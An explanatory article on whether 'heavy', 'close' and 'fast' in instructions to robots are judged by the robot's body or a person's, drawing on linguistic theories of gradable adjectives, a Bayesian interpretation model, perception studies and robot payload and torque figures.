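# Robot-relative and human-relative readings of "heavy", "close" and "fast"

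## What does it mean for "heavy" to depend on a body?

When a person uses words such as "heavy", "close" and "fast" to a robot, the words can be understood in two ways. On a robot-relative reading, the robot's own strength, reach, speed or stopping ability determines when the word applies. On a human-relative reading, a person's body determines this. The difference seldom matters between people, since most adults are of roughly similar size and strength. Robots vary far more, and people can now instruct them in everyday language, so the same sentence can refer to different objects depending on whose body sets the standard.

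Suppose a person asks a robot to clear a storeroom and adds, "leave the heavy boxes". The room holds three boxes, of 2, 5 and 15 kg, and any of three bodies could set the standard for "heavy". The first is a small robot arm, the Franka Research 3, which weighs about 18 kg and has a rated payload of 3 kg and a maximum reach of 855 mm, according to its maker's datasheet (Franka Robotics, *Franka Research 3*, 2026). The second is a humanoid that lifts 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), a safety test from Google DeepMind, gave language models these limits to reason with. The third is an adult person, who has no datasheet listing a lifting limit.

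| Body that sets the standard | 2 kg box | 5 kg box | 15 kg box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that lifts 3 kg | not heavy | heavy | heavy |
| Humanoid that lifts 20 kg with two arms | not heavy | not heavy | heavy only if the word starts where one arm no longer suffices |
| Adult person | not heavy | doubtful | heavy |

So the robot should leave two boxes, one, or none, depending on whose body defines "heavy". The entries for the adult are everyday judgements, and a warehouse worker might dispute them. The entries for the robots also rest on a choice, which is to start "heavy" at the lifting limit. It could equally start at half the limit, and then even the 2 kg box would be heavy for the arm. "Heavy for a humanoid" also remains vague until the humanoid is specified. Boston Dynamics gives its Atlas robot an instant weight capacity of 50 kg, so the 15 kg box would be a modest load for it.

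### Scale, standard and comparison class

Linguists call "heavy" a gradable adjective, meaning that it places things on a scale and applies to them once they pass some point on it. A box can be very heavy, or heavier than another box, whereas a bomb can hardly be "very atomic", an example from Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005). In their account, the adjective supplies a measure that takes an object and returns its degree, which for "heavy" is its weight. The possible degrees, in order, make up the scale. The plain form, as in "this box is heavy", compares the object's degree with a standard, or threshold. That standard depends on a comparison class, which is the set of things the speaker is judging the box against.

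In simplified symbols, box *x* is heavy when

*w*(*x*) > *θ*(*C*),

where *w*(*x*) is the weight of the box, *C* is the comparison class and *θ*(*C*) is the standard for that class. In ordinary cases, Kennedy and McNally suppose, the standard is a norm or average computed from the class. They illustrate this with the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission. "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive" is therefore false in a conversation about missions to outer space. It is true in a conversation about things named Pathfinder, which include compasses, mountain bikes and sport utility vehicles. The cost of the mission is the same in both.

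The storeroom works the same way. If the comparison class is the three boxes and the standard is their average weight, *θ* is about 7.3 kg and only the 15 kg box is heavy. If someone adds two 40 kg boxes, the average rises to 20.4 kg and the 15 kg box is no longer heavy, though its weight hasn't changed. Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, describes a similar case in which a speaker sorts two blocks into a tall one and a short one. When several taller blocks are added, the block that was tall counts as short, but Klein holds that the speaker made no mistake the first time. On this account, the comparison class is often whatever the people in the conversation are talking about.

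Klein rejects degrees, arguing that they can only be defined by someone who already understands "taller than". Instead, the adjective sorts the comparison class into things it definitely applies to, things it definitely doesn't apply to, and a gap in between, rather than dividing the class at a single point. For an adult, the 5 kg box falls into that gap. Degrees are convenient for a robot with a force sensor, because it already has a number. But with or without degrees, the account needs a comparison class, which is the part that matters for the storeroom.

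Neither account, as it stands, includes a body. One can work out an average over boxes without knowing who will lift them. But weight matters to people largely because of the effort of lifting, and it is natural to hear "heavy" as "heavy to lift", which raises the question of who is lifting. One can add this to the formula by letting the standard depend on a body *B* as well, written as *θ*(*C*, *B*). Theories differ on what fixes *B*, or *θ* itself, in a given conversation.

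A speaker can also state the degree outright, as in "Leave the boxes heavier than 10 kg." The instruction then depends on neither a comparison class nor a body, though people rarely talk like that in a storeroom.

### Weight, threshold and body

An instruction such as "leave the heavy boxes" raises three questions for a robot, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

How much a box weighs is a question of measurement. *From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019) defines heaviness as physics does, as the force that gravity exerts on an object's mass. Researchers can measure it with a kitchen-type scale with a resolution of 1 g, or a robot can lift the object and calculate it from the effort in its joints. In this sense everything has some heaviness, even a feather, and no threshold separates heavy objects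 from light ones.

Even a perfect reading of 5.000 kg doesn't settle at what weight "heavy" starts to apply, or whose body determines that weight. These are separate questions. Someone might be sure that the robot's strength is what counts and still not know whether "heavy" starts at half its payload or at its full payload. Two people might agree that "heavy" starts where lifting becomes a strain but disagree about whose strain they mean.

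Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, offer a vocabulary that fits these questions quite well. They use uncertainty for incomplete knowledge, vagueness for concepts without a definite boundary, and ambiguity for an expression with two or more distinct interpretations. "Move closer to the table", in a room with several tables, is ambiguous as to the table and vague as to how close. On this scheme an unknown box weight is uncertainty, the missing cut-off for "heavy" is vagueness, and the choice of body is ambiguity. The remedies differ accordingly. A better sensor removes uncertainty about the weight and does nothing for the other two. (Sun and colleagues' own examples of ambiguity concern which apple, table or room the speaker means. Extending the term to bodies goes a step beyond them, but a small one.)

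### Whose body could it be?

One obvious choice of body is the robot's own. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes an early case, a robot called Ripley, whose designers defined "heavy" and "light" by the relative ease of lifting an object. Ripley could also switch between "my left" and "your left", taking the speaker's point of view when the words required it. Choosing whose strength "heavy" is relative to would be much the same kind of switch.

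"Heavy" can also depend on the speaker's body. A person recovering from a back operation who says "leave the heavy boxes, I'll ask my son" may well mean both the 5 kg box and the 15 kg one. Someone who loads lorries for a living may not consider either box heavy.

"Heavy" can also mean heavy for a typical adult, who need not be anyone present. Parcel labels and manuals use the word this way. A language model may lean towards this standard without anyone having chosen it, if it has a human-scale prior, meaning a default expectation about weight, size or speed that it learned from text people wrote about human life.

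A fourth possibility is that "heavy" is relative to the person the action affects, who may be hurt or may be receiving the object. If a robot hands the 5 kg box to a small child, the child's strength matters more than that of the robot, the speaker or the average adult. Likewise, if someone is standing under the shelf, that person's body matters more. "Human-relative" covers the speaker, the typical adult and the affected person, but the same box can be heavy for one and not for another, so the label is of little use unless the writer specifies which one is meant.

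Finally, the standard may depend only on the comparison class and not on any body. A heavy mug is heavy for a mug, even if the arm, the humanoid and the adult could all lift it easily. Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019) remark in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* that a heavy mug weighs less than a light suitcase, and they list such words among the problems their system does not yet handle.

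In their system, a robot grasped, lifted, lowered, dropped, pressed and pushed each of 32 objects while a microphone and the force sensors in its arm recorded the results. The words came from people, many of them paid online workers, who looked at pictures of the objects and answered whether they would use a given word for each one. The system then trained classifiers to connect the recordings with the answers. If it learns "heavy" this way, the evidence comes from the robot's arm, but people's answers determine which objects count as heavy. A robot can therefore feel weight with its own sensors without having a robot-relative "heavy".

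"Close" and "fast" can also be read relative to a robot or to a person. A cup 1.2 m away is close for a person who can take a step, but out of reach for an arm bolted to a table. "Close" and "fast" also involve the protective separation distance, which has no counterpart in judging whether a box is heavy. It is the distance a robot must keep from a person so that it can stop before contact.

### What a robot can lift is a separate matter

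The arm with a 3 kg payload cannot lift the 5 kg box, whatever "heavy" means. Payload is the greatest mass that a maker rates a robot to carry under stated conditions, and it does not change from one conversation to another. A capability check tests whether the robot can carry out an action, whatever the words of the instruction mean.

Suppose the speaker means "heavy" by the standard of a typical adult and has only the 15 kg box in mind. The arm should then move the 2 kg and 5 kg boxes, but it can move only the 2 kg one. Two boxes stay behind, as on the robot-relative reading, but for different reasons. The instruction excludes the 15 kg box, while the arm is too weak to move the 5 kg box. The speaker expected the 5 kg box to be moved, so the robot ought to report that it wasn't. This is a case of abstention, which covers declining to act and asking first when an instruction is unclear or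 the robot cannot carry it out.

The humanoid, by contrast, easily passes the capability check for the 15 kg box. It should still leave the box where it is, because the speaker said so and passing the check gives the robot no new permission.

A robot-relative standard for "heavy" has to sit somewhere below the robot's payload limit if the word is to be useful in requests as well as prohibitions. If "heavy" meant "above my payload", no robot could ever obey the order "carry the heavy box to the door". People give each other such orders all the time and expect them to be carried out.

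Some robot software already separates what the user asked for from what the robot can do. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, SayCan. A language model scores how well each candidate step responds to the instruction, a separate score expresses how feasible the matching skill is in the robot's current situation, and the system multiplies the two. It therefore rejects even a step that fits the instruction perfectly if the feasibility score is near zero. But if the language model takes "heavy" in the wrong sense, the multiplication does not correct the error, and the robot will carry the wrong box if it is able to.

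### Planner, VLA and system instruction

Many current robots use one model to interpret instructions and another to move the arm. The first, the planner, is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, and it breaks the instruction into steps. In Wang and colleagues' example, "Make a salad" becomes steps such as "take the lettuce out from the fridge". The second, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns images and short instructions into movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind planner that works out the steps, hands the movements to a VLA and tracks the task's progress on video. The planner receives "Leave the heavy boxes" first, so if it misinterprets "heavy", it can send the VLA to the wrong box.

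One model may control several bodies. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the same VLA controls both Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid and a two-armed Franka platform. The body affects what an instruction means as well as how the motors carry it out. *Physical AI* (2026) defines a robot's embodiment as the arrangement of its hardware, including its shape, mass distribution, available movements and ways of making contact, and observes that a change anywhere in the system can change what an action means. Even replacing a rigid fingertip with a soft pad alters the grip.

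The planner usually learns about its body from text. *Which objects help me to act effectively?* (2024) gives a language model a written description of the robot, including its type and dimensions, and the model suggests different objects to stand on for a small robot than for a large one. Such a description need not mention strength. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the information about the body included the format of two actions, "pick" and "place", which would not help a planner decide what is heavy.

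Developers can put firmer limits in the system instruction, a standing text that the model receives along with the user's message. Such a limit on a particular body is called an embodiment constraint. For the humanoid in Jindal and colleagues' test, the system instruction set a maximum payload of 10 kg per arm, required both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and ended with "I cannot lift objects over 20kg." The user then asked the model to point to the items in a picture that met the constraints. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses the same payload figures.

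That text gives the planner enough information for a capability check, provided the planner can judge weights, but it does not define "heavy". The planner might call an object heavy above 10 kg, where the robot needs its second arm, or above 20 kg, where it can no longer lift the object. It might also ignore both figures and use the word for whatever an adult would find heavy.

Models had trouble even with the plain limits. Jindal and colleagues tested leading models of September 2025 on 164 image-constraint pairs, which covered payload, grippers and other limits. The models pointed to a forbidden object in between 38.6% and 75% of cases. Part of the difficulty may be judging weight, since the models had to infer an object's physical properties from its looks. Hansen and Xu report that newer planners follow physical constraints better, and Google DeepMind now also tests whether a planner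 can tell that a task is impossible and ask a person for help.

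## Whose body sets the standard when a person speaks to a robot?

The sentence "leave the heavy boxes" doesn't mention a body, so if a body sets the standard, the listener has to work out which one from something other than the words. Linguists and philosophers have proposed that where "heavy" starts could depend on several things, including the comparison class, the interests of the people talking, a purpose, and a judge whose opinion counts. They had people in mind, but their proposals also apply to the arm that lifts 3 kg, and they give different answers for it.

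### Comparison classes

For Klein, whether an adjective like "tall" applies to someone depends on the comparison class. In one of his examples, someone watching jockeys weigh in before a race remarks that Bill is tall. Bill is tall among the jockeys. Sam, a basketball player whom nobody has mentioned, is much taller, but in that conversation "tall" is neither true nor false of him because he is outside the class.

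If the three boxes in the storeroom are being compared only with each other, the arm, the humanoid and a person doing the job should all leave the same ones. A body can still affect the standard indirectly. Suppose the arm usually moves parts of about 1 kg, and the speaker is comparing the boxes with those parts. Then even the 2 kg box is heavy, although the arm lifts it without trouble. This isn't quite a robot-relative reading, because the standard comes from the arm's usual work rather than its strength.

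Listeners infer the comparison class partly from the noun, but the noun is a weaker clue than it looks. "That Great Dane is big" could mean big for a Great Dane or big for a dog. *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference* starts from the idea that the subject noun may be there only to point out the right animal, in which case listeners should rely on it less when they choose a class. Three preregistered experiments supported this. By the same reasoning, "that box is heavy" leaves more room for a class other than boxes than "that is a heavy box" does.

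Klein also shows that the class can change within a sentence. A customer in a furniture shop can point to an armchair and then to a sofa and say "This is comfortable, and that is too", meaning a comfortable chair and a comfortable sofa. A pronoun can't shift like this. "Jude drank some of that, and Leo did too" never means that Jude drank whisky and Leo drank squash, even if the speaker points to each drink. So the standard doesn't behave like a hidden pronoun with one fixed value. If someone tells the arm and the humanoid together to leave the heavy boxes, the order could in principle refer to different boxes for each robot.

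Even once the comparison class is settled, its average makes a poor threshold. Bylinina, in *Functional Standards and the Absolute / Relative Distinction*, repeats an old counterexample in which Nadia is taller than the average gymnast but still not tall for a gymnast. Similarly, the average weight in the storeroom is about 7.3 kg, but a 7.5 kg box wouldn't be heavy just for being 200 g above it. Bylinina also quotes Kennedy's later work, which leaves the threshold open as the "contextually appropriate standard of comparison, whatever that is", but a robot has to specify that standard.

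### Interests

Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, fills in part of it. Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, analyses "that car is expensive" as "that car costs significantly more than is typical". Carried over to weight, box *x* is heavy when

*w*(*x*) !> norm(*C*),

where !> stands for "is significantly greater than" and norm(*C*) is the norm for the comparison class. Whether a difference is significant depends on its size and also on people's interests.

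The norm need not be an average either. A hundred bottles in a home refrigerator are a lot of beer, even if they are too few for the guests the host has invited. The milk in a supermarket counts as a lot, even though the amount is typical for supermarkets, because it is more than shoppers will need that day. Someone driving through Iowa may exclaim at the amount of corn because there is more than they expected just then. Similarly, a speaker may call a shoebox full of coins heavy because it weighs more than a shoebox should, which has little to do with anyone's strength.

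Interests matter most near a boundary. When Graff spills a few grains while making coffee, the amounts with and without them are "the same for present purposes", since the trouble of telling them apart outweighs the benefit. If the purpose were to tip a finely balanced scale, a single grain could make the difference. Similarly, a 2.9 kg box and a 3.1 kg box are the same for present purposes to someone carrying them to a car. On Graff's account, both are then heavy or neither is, even though the arm's payload limit falls between them. The difference becomes significant only if the speaker has an interest in whether the arm can lift the boxes. On this account, the robot's body can affect what counts as heavy, but only through what people care about.

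Graff says that whose interests count is a delicate question and tries to set it aside. The question can't be set aside in the storeroom, where the speaker may want the job finished, the robot's owner may want to spare its joints, and the person who unpacks the boxes tomorrow may want none above shoulder height. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises Graff's approach as a solution to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how a series of tiny steps can lead from something clearly heavy to something clearly not. That objection concerns how a standard behaves along such a series, which is a separate problem from choosing between the owner's interests and the speaker's.

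The speaker may also have no standard yet. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, treats vagueness as indecision about where to draw lines. On this view, assertions constrain plans for action as well as describing the world. A person who says "leave the heavy boxes" may have a plan for the 2 kg and 15 kg boxes but not for the 5 kg one. Information about the speaker's strength or habits would then not reveal the intended threshold, because there isn't one, though a question might prompt the speaker to decide.

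### Purposes, and "too heavy for you to lift"

Adding a phrase with "for" often makes the standard explicit, but these phrases have different functions. In Bylinina's examples, "John is tall for a 3-year-old" names a comparison class and implies that John is three. "This cake is tasty for Paul" names a judge, the person whose taste counts. "This hat is expensive for a 3-year-old" means that the hat costs more than suits the purpose of buying one for a child of that age. Here the phrase names neither a comparison class nor a judge, since the hat is not a child and the child need not have an opinion about prices. Bylinina calls this kind of standard a functional standard. A purpose is compatible with a range of degrees, and the top of that range is the standard.

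"That box is heavy for the arm" fits the last pattern. The box isn't an arm, so the phrase can't name a comparison class that includes it, and the arm isn't giving an opinion. If the purpose is for the arm to lift the box, a simplified version of Bylinina's formula is

*w*(*x*) > max{*d* : the arm can lift a box of weight *d*}.

With the arm's rated payload on the right-hand side, the threshold is 3 kg, so the 5 kg and 15 kg boxes are heavy. This is the clearest support in the linguistic literature for a robot-relative reading, because what a single body can do sets the standard.

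Bylinina's evidence that such standards are unusual comes from modifiers like "slightly". English speakers avoid "slightly tall for a basketball player", which Bylinina explains by saying that the ordinary standard for "tall" is too fuzzy to give "slightly" a definite point to measure from. They accept "slightly deep for a 3-year-old" about a swimming pool, where the purpose seems to supply a sharper point. That point still isn't perfectly sharp, since "expensive for me now" could refer to a person's income this year or to the $110 in their wallet. "Heavy for the arm" could likewise refer to lifting once or all day.

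The storeroom order, however, has no "for" phrase. Bylinina discusses a construction slightly closer to it, as in "*Middlemarch* is a long book to assign". The purpose is in the sentence, but it belongs grammatically with "book", not "long", so it appears to influence the standard through the context. If so, a purpose can set the standard without attaching to the adjective. That a purpose nobody has mentioned can do the same is a further assumption, which seems reasonable when everyone knows why the boxes are being moved and riskier when they don't.

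"The 5 kg box is too heavy for you to lift", said to the arm, names both the body and the action. On the analysis that Bylinina adopts from von Stechow, "Bertha is too old" means roughly that Bertha is older than she may be. Similarly, the sentence about the box means roughly that it is heavier than any box the arm can lift. Because the comparison is explicit, it can include a number. People can say that the box is "2 kg too heavy for the arm to lift", but they don't say that it is "2 kg heavy for the arm". Adding two 40 kg boxes to the room doesn't affect whether the original sentence is true.

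The sentence with "too" is also a claim about capability, and a trial lift could refute it. A person who merely calls the 5 kg box heavy is not mistaken if the humanoid then picks it up in one hand. The instruction "leave anything that's too heavy for you to lift" has the robot judge the weight, so the speaker needn't know its payload. The words "for you to lift" are needed to make the robot's lifting ability the standard, because "that box is too heavy" on its own might mean too heavy for the shelf or for the speaker's mother.

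### The judge and the lifter

"Fun" and "tasty" depend on someone's experience more obviously than "heavy" does. If one person says that roller coasters are fun and another says they aren't, they contradict each other, yet neither seems to be wrong. Lasersohn, in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, explains this by making truth relative to a judge, an individual whom the context supplies, as well as to a world and a time. One person asserts the same thing that the other denies, and each can be right relative to a different context. Sassoon, in *Restricted Quantification over Tastes*, tries to explain such disagreements without a judge, by restricting which measures of taste a conversation leaves open.

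Bylinina (2016), in *Judge-Dependence in Degree Constructions*, extends the point to "tall" by arguing that whether "John is tall" is true depends partly on whose opinion the speaker is expressing. But while "John finds Mary tall" is good English, "John finds Mary taller than Jane" is odd, because a tape measure can show who is taller. A scale can likewise show that the 5 kg box outweighs the 2 kg box, so opinions can differ only about where "heavy" starts.

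Bylinina reports a proposal by Paenen that when a sentence doesn't say whose opinion it expresses, the perspective is the speaker's by default, though other words can shift it. For the arm, this predicts that the 5 kg box is heavy if the speaker would call it heavy.

Even if the speaker is always the judge, the standard for "heavy" could still be robot-relative. The judge is the person whose opinion counts, and the lifter is the one whose strength the opinion concerns. A parent who says that a school bag is heavy is the judge, but the child is the lifter. When someone watching the arm says "I'd call that heavy for you", the person is the judge and the robot is the lifter. Lasersohn's theory includes a judge but, for "heavy", leaves open who the lifter is.

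Orders also make it harder to maintain that two judges can both be right. Two colleagues who disagree about whether the 5 kg box is heavy can leave the disagreement unresolved, but a robot that takes orders from both must either move the box or leave it, so its designer has to decide whose judgement it follows.

### Inferring the threshold from what people say

A listener who doesn't know the threshold can sometimes infer it. Lassiter and Goodman, in *Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation* (2017), model a listener who hears a word such as "heavy" and works out two unknowns together, the weight of the thing and the threshold for the word. In the notation used here,

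P(*x*, *θ* | "heavy") ∝ P(*x*) · P(*θ*) · S("heavy" | *x*, *θ*).

P(*x*) is how common weight *x* is, P(*θ*) is the listener's starting belief about the threshold, and S is the probability that a speaker would choose the word for a thing of that weight, given that threshold. The speaker in the model prefers words that are informative and cheap to say:

S(*u* | *x*, *θ*) ∝ exp(*α*[log L(*x* | *u*, *θ*) − cost(*u*)]).

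*L* is the probability that a literal-minded listener would assign to the true weight after hearing *u*, and *α* is how strongly the speaker favours the better option. A very low threshold makes "heavy" true of nearly everything and therefore uninformative, while a very high one makes it informative but almost never true. The listener therefore expects a threshold in between, which varies with the weights common in the class.

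The model doesn't include whose body sets the standard, but one can add this as a variable *B* by splitting the starting belief into P(*B*) · P(*θ* | *B*). Suppose a closed cupboard holds one box, which is equally likely to weigh 2, 5 or 15 kg. A person who knows the weight can say "it's heavy" or say nothing. The threshold *θ* is 10 kg if the person has their own body in mind and 3 kg if they have the arm in mind. The arm's software starts with a 70% probability for the speaker's body and 30% for the arm's. Let *α* be 1, and assume that both options take no effort.

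With a 3 kg threshold, "heavy" leaves the 5 kg and 15 kg boxes at a probability of 1/2 each, while silence leaves all three at 1/3. The speaker therefore says "heavy" of either box with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. With a 10 kg threshold, the word singles out the 15 kg box, and the probability rises to 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Multiplying by the starting beliefs gives these weights (the factor of 1/3 for each box cancels out):

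| Body the speaker has in mind | 2 kg | 5 kg | 15 kg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's, threshold 10 kg | 0 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Arm's, threshold 3 kg | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.360 |

Dividing by the sum, 0.885, gives a 41% probability that the arm's body sets the standard, up from 30%. The probability rises because the arm's threshold is lower, so "heavy" applies more often. The probability that the box weighs 15 kg is about 80%.

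If the software then learns that the box weighs 5 kg, the speaker must have been judging by the arm, at least in this small model. If the box weighs 15 kg, the probability that the speaker was judging by their own body is 74%, barely more than at the start. So a listener learns much more about people's standard from what they call a middling box than from what they call a box that everyone finds heavy.

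The numbers 70 and 30 are invented for the example, and the result depends heavily on them. If the speaker's body started at 95%, the weights would be 0.06 for the arm and 0.7125 for the speaker, and the same remark would raise the arm's share only from 5% to about 8%. Sensible starting values would have to come from evidence about how people judge magnitudes and how they talk to robots.

### Judging by one's own body, and by someone else's

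People judge some magnitudes by their own bodies. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" for an action that the surroundings offer to a particular animal, and *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) sets out his theory. For example, a surface at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a toddler.

Warren tested the idea on stairs in *Perceiving Affordances* (1984). Short and tall participants looked at pictures of stairs with different step heights and judged which they could climb normally, without using their hands. The tall group's limit was higher in centimetres, but both groups' limits were about 0.88 of leg length. At that ratio, someone with 80 cm legs would judge steps climbable up to about 70 cm, and someone with 95 cm legs up to about 84 cm. The step height that took the least energy to climb was about a quarter of leg length,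 and participants choosing by sight preferred steps close to that height.

Warren's study is good evidence that people can perceive a height relative to the length of their own legs. It is weaker evidence about words, since Warren asked what people could climb, not what they would call "high". Participants were also judging what they could do themselves, whereas a person instructing a robot is asking another body to act.

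People can also take other bodies into account. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, point out that someone giving directions to a wheelchair user has to consider the terrain as well as the turns. Their model of how people reason about such plans combines a jointed body, its movements and the physics of nearby objects, and it assigns lower probability to plans that take more kinetic energy. In one experiment, 60 participants inferred goals and actions from scenes of someone building with blocks, for instance whether the builder would pick up one block or use both hands. The model matched human judgements closely and did better than simple rules with no representation of a body.

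So a speaker could in principle judge "heavy" by the robot's body. But the bodies in this study were human, and its participants knew from experience how human bodies move, while a robot's strength is harder to guess.

### How people speak to robots and judge their abilities

Speakers often adopt the robot's position when they use spatial language. Moratz, Fischer and Tenbrink, in *Cognitive Modeling of Spatial Reference for Human-Robot Interaction* (2001), had people type instructions that sent a mobile robot to one of several objects. When participants used words such as "left" and "right", they generally meant the robot's left and right. This gives only limited support to a robot-relative reading of "heavy", because a speaker can see which way a robot is facing but can't see that its arm can lift no more than 3 kg.

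People draw conclusions from how a robot moves. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) kept the path of a robot arm carrying a cup the same and varied only its timing. They first asked 61 online participants open questions about the robot and what was in the cup, which most commonly drew the answers "water" and "nothing" for the contents. Another 40 participants then rated the robot and the weight of the object on 7-point scales. They judged the object lighter when the arm moved faster. Pauses made the arm seem less competent and less confident, but had no significant effect on the judged weight.

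Participants seem to have attributed the pauses to the robot rather than to a heavy load, and some commented that it appeared to be planning. Zhou and colleagues modelled the weight judgements with Bayes' rule, as in the cupboard example, but used the arm's timing as evidence instead of a word. The modelled observer expects the arm to trade off speed against the object's momentum, so slow movement suggests a large mass. The model's output correlated with the average ratings at 0.93, compared with an average of 0.18 when the researchers fitted it to random data. A version based on the effort in the robot's joints explained the ratings less well. The researchers chose the model's settings to fit these same ratings, so the correlation shows that the model can describe them but doesn't show whether it would predict new ones.

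The result suggests that speakers may not learn a robot's limits by watching it. As Zhou and colleagues note, a robot needn't move differently with a heavier object. The Franka arm could carry 2.9 kg at the same speed as an empty cup and then fail to lift 3.1 kg. Its appearance may not help either, since it reaches further than most people's arms but lifts far less.

None of these experiments asked people which boxes they mean by "heavy" when they speak to a robot, or what distance counts as "close" and what speed as "fast". Thomason and colleagues came closest by asking online workers about their own use of such words. Their question didn't say who would lift the object, so we can't tell from the answers whether people judged weight against their own strength or against what is normal for a mug.

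### The robot, the speaker or the purpose

The case for using the robot's body as the standard starts from how people talk to each other. When an adult asks a child to help carry the shopping and adds "leave the heavy bags", the adult means heavy for the child and needn't say so. A robot doing the lifting is in the child's place, so "heavy" should mean heavy for the robot. Bylinina's functional standard gives the same result, and so does the habit of taking the robot's viewpoint for left and right.

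But the adult knows roughly what the child can carry. A speaker who believes the arm is as strong as a person and wants the 5 kg box moved doesn't mean "above 3 kg" by "heavy". Some speakers surely do mean "heavy for you, whatever that is". But if "heavy" starts at the humanoid's 20 kg limit, the humanoid should move all three boxes, and a speaker who had the 15 kg box in mind when saying "heavy" would be surprised to see it moved.

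The main reason to favour the speaker's body is that people know their own strength far better than a robot's. Warren's participants measured stairs by their own legs without being told to, and if the perspective defaults to the speaker, it would be natural to use the speaker's strength too. But the one who judges the weight may not be the one who lifts it, as with the parent and the school bag. The robot may also have as little information about the speaker's strength as the speaker has about the robot's, particularly if the order comes from another room. A planner that then assumes the strength of a typical adult is using a different standard from the speaker's own, even though both are human-relative.

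Letting the purpose decide explains why different bodies matter on different occasions. If the speaker wants to spare the joints of the robot's arm, the arm's strength matters. If an elderly relative will unpack the boxes, the relative's strength matters. If the far shelf is cracked, no one's strength matters, and "heavy" means heavy enough to break the shelf. Neither a rule that always uses the robot's body nor one that always uses the speaker's covers all three cases.

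Of the three, the speaker's purpose has the best claim to decide whose body sets the standard, but it can be hard to apply. People often leave their purposes unsaid or have several at once, and a robot that guesses the wrong purpose will also choose the wrong body. Even the right purpose may leave the threshold vague, since "the boxes my aunt can't manage" isn't a number of kilograms, and an order to leave boxes alone may call for a different margin from an order to fetch them. A fixed rule avoids these problems only by ignoring the purpose, and then it gets the aunt's boxes or the cracked shelf wrong. When the purpose isn't clear, the robot can ask why the speaker wants the boxes left alone, which is probably easier to answer than how many kilograms "heavy" means.

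## How do the limits behind "heavy" differ between robots and people?

A robot's payload is a number of kilograms, but it holds only under particular conditions, so the robot's body is a harder standard to apply than it looks. The limits that ergonomists, who study how to fit work to people, have set for human lifting also hold only under particular conditions.

### What a payload figure measures

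The draft standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO, 2025) defines a load as the force or torque at the mounting surface at the end of the arm, where the gripper attaches. The rated load is the greatest load the robot can take there in normal operating conditions while still meeting all its performance specifications. It includes the gripper as well as the object. If the arm with a 3 kg payload has a 0.7 kg gripper, 2.3 kg remains for the box, so the 2 kg box still passes the capability check but a 2.5 kg box doesn't.

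ISO also defines a limiting load, the most that a robot can take without damage under restricted operating conditions. A robot may therefore be able to hold more than its rated payload without breaking, though perhaps only slowly or less accurately. Epson's *C12XL 6-Axis Robot* lists a rated payload of 3 kg and a maximum of 12 kg for one industrial arm. If "heavy" starts at the payload limit, the 5 kg box is heavy for that arm by its rated payload but not by its maximum.

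### Torque and distance

A load at the end of an outstretched arm pulls the arm down around its joints, and the motors have to resist that turning force, or torque. When the arm is still, the torque on a joint such as the shoulder is

*τ* = *m* × *g* × *d*,

where *m* is the mass of the load, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *d* is the horizontal distance from the joint to the load's centre of gravity. A 3 kg load at 0.85 m gives 3 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 25 N·m. A 5 kg load at 0.5 m gives 5 × 9.81 × 0.5, which is also about 25 N·m. The shoulder has to work equally hard in both cases.

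Keeping the 5 kg box close isn't enough to let the arm lift it. Franka Robotics gives the four joints nearest the base a limit of 87 N·m each, but the shoulder uses part of that to hold up most of the arm, which weighs six times its payload, and needs torque in reserve for starting and stopping. The three joints nearest the gripper have a limit of only 12 N·m each. A 3 kg load hanging 0.4 m to the side of one of them uses up nearly all of that, however close the load is to the shoulder.

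Some makers therefore let the payload vary with the position of the load. Rainbow Robotics' *Robot Arm Maximum Payload* ties it to the distance between the mounting surface and the load's centre of gravity. Universal Robots has users measure how far off-centre the load is and read the maximum payload from a curve. If there is a gripper, they first have to combine it with the object:

*d* = (*m*₁*d*₁ + *m*₂*d*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

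Suppose the 0.7 kg gripper has its centre of gravity 5 cm from the mounting surface and the 2 kg box has its centre of gravity 20 cm away. Together they act like a single 2.7 kg load centred about 16 cm away. So a bulky box can exceed the limit even if a compact box of the same weight doesn't. Universal Robots' *Payload* tells users to set the weight and centre of gravity accurately, which is feasible in a factory that handles one product all day. In a storeroom of closed boxes, the robot has to estimate both.

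A robot arm's reach doesn't reliably indicate how much it can lift. Universal Robots' *UR5e Technical specification* (2025) lists a reach of 850 mm, almost the same as the Franka arm's, and a payload of 5 kg.

### Speed and grip

When a robot lifts a load with upward acceleration *a*, the force on the arm rises from *mg* to *m*(*g* + *a*). Franka Emika's *Robot and interface specifications* gives a shoulder acceleration limit of 7.5 rad/s² for the arm that preceded the Research 3, which is about 6.4 m/s² at 0.85 m from the shoulder. At that acceleration, a 3 kg load exerts about 49 N instead of 29 N, and its torque on the shoulder rises from 25 to 41 N·m. A 1.8 kg load accelerating upwards at this rate puts about as much torque on the shoulder as a 3 kg load at rest. Braking sharply while lowering a load has the same effect.

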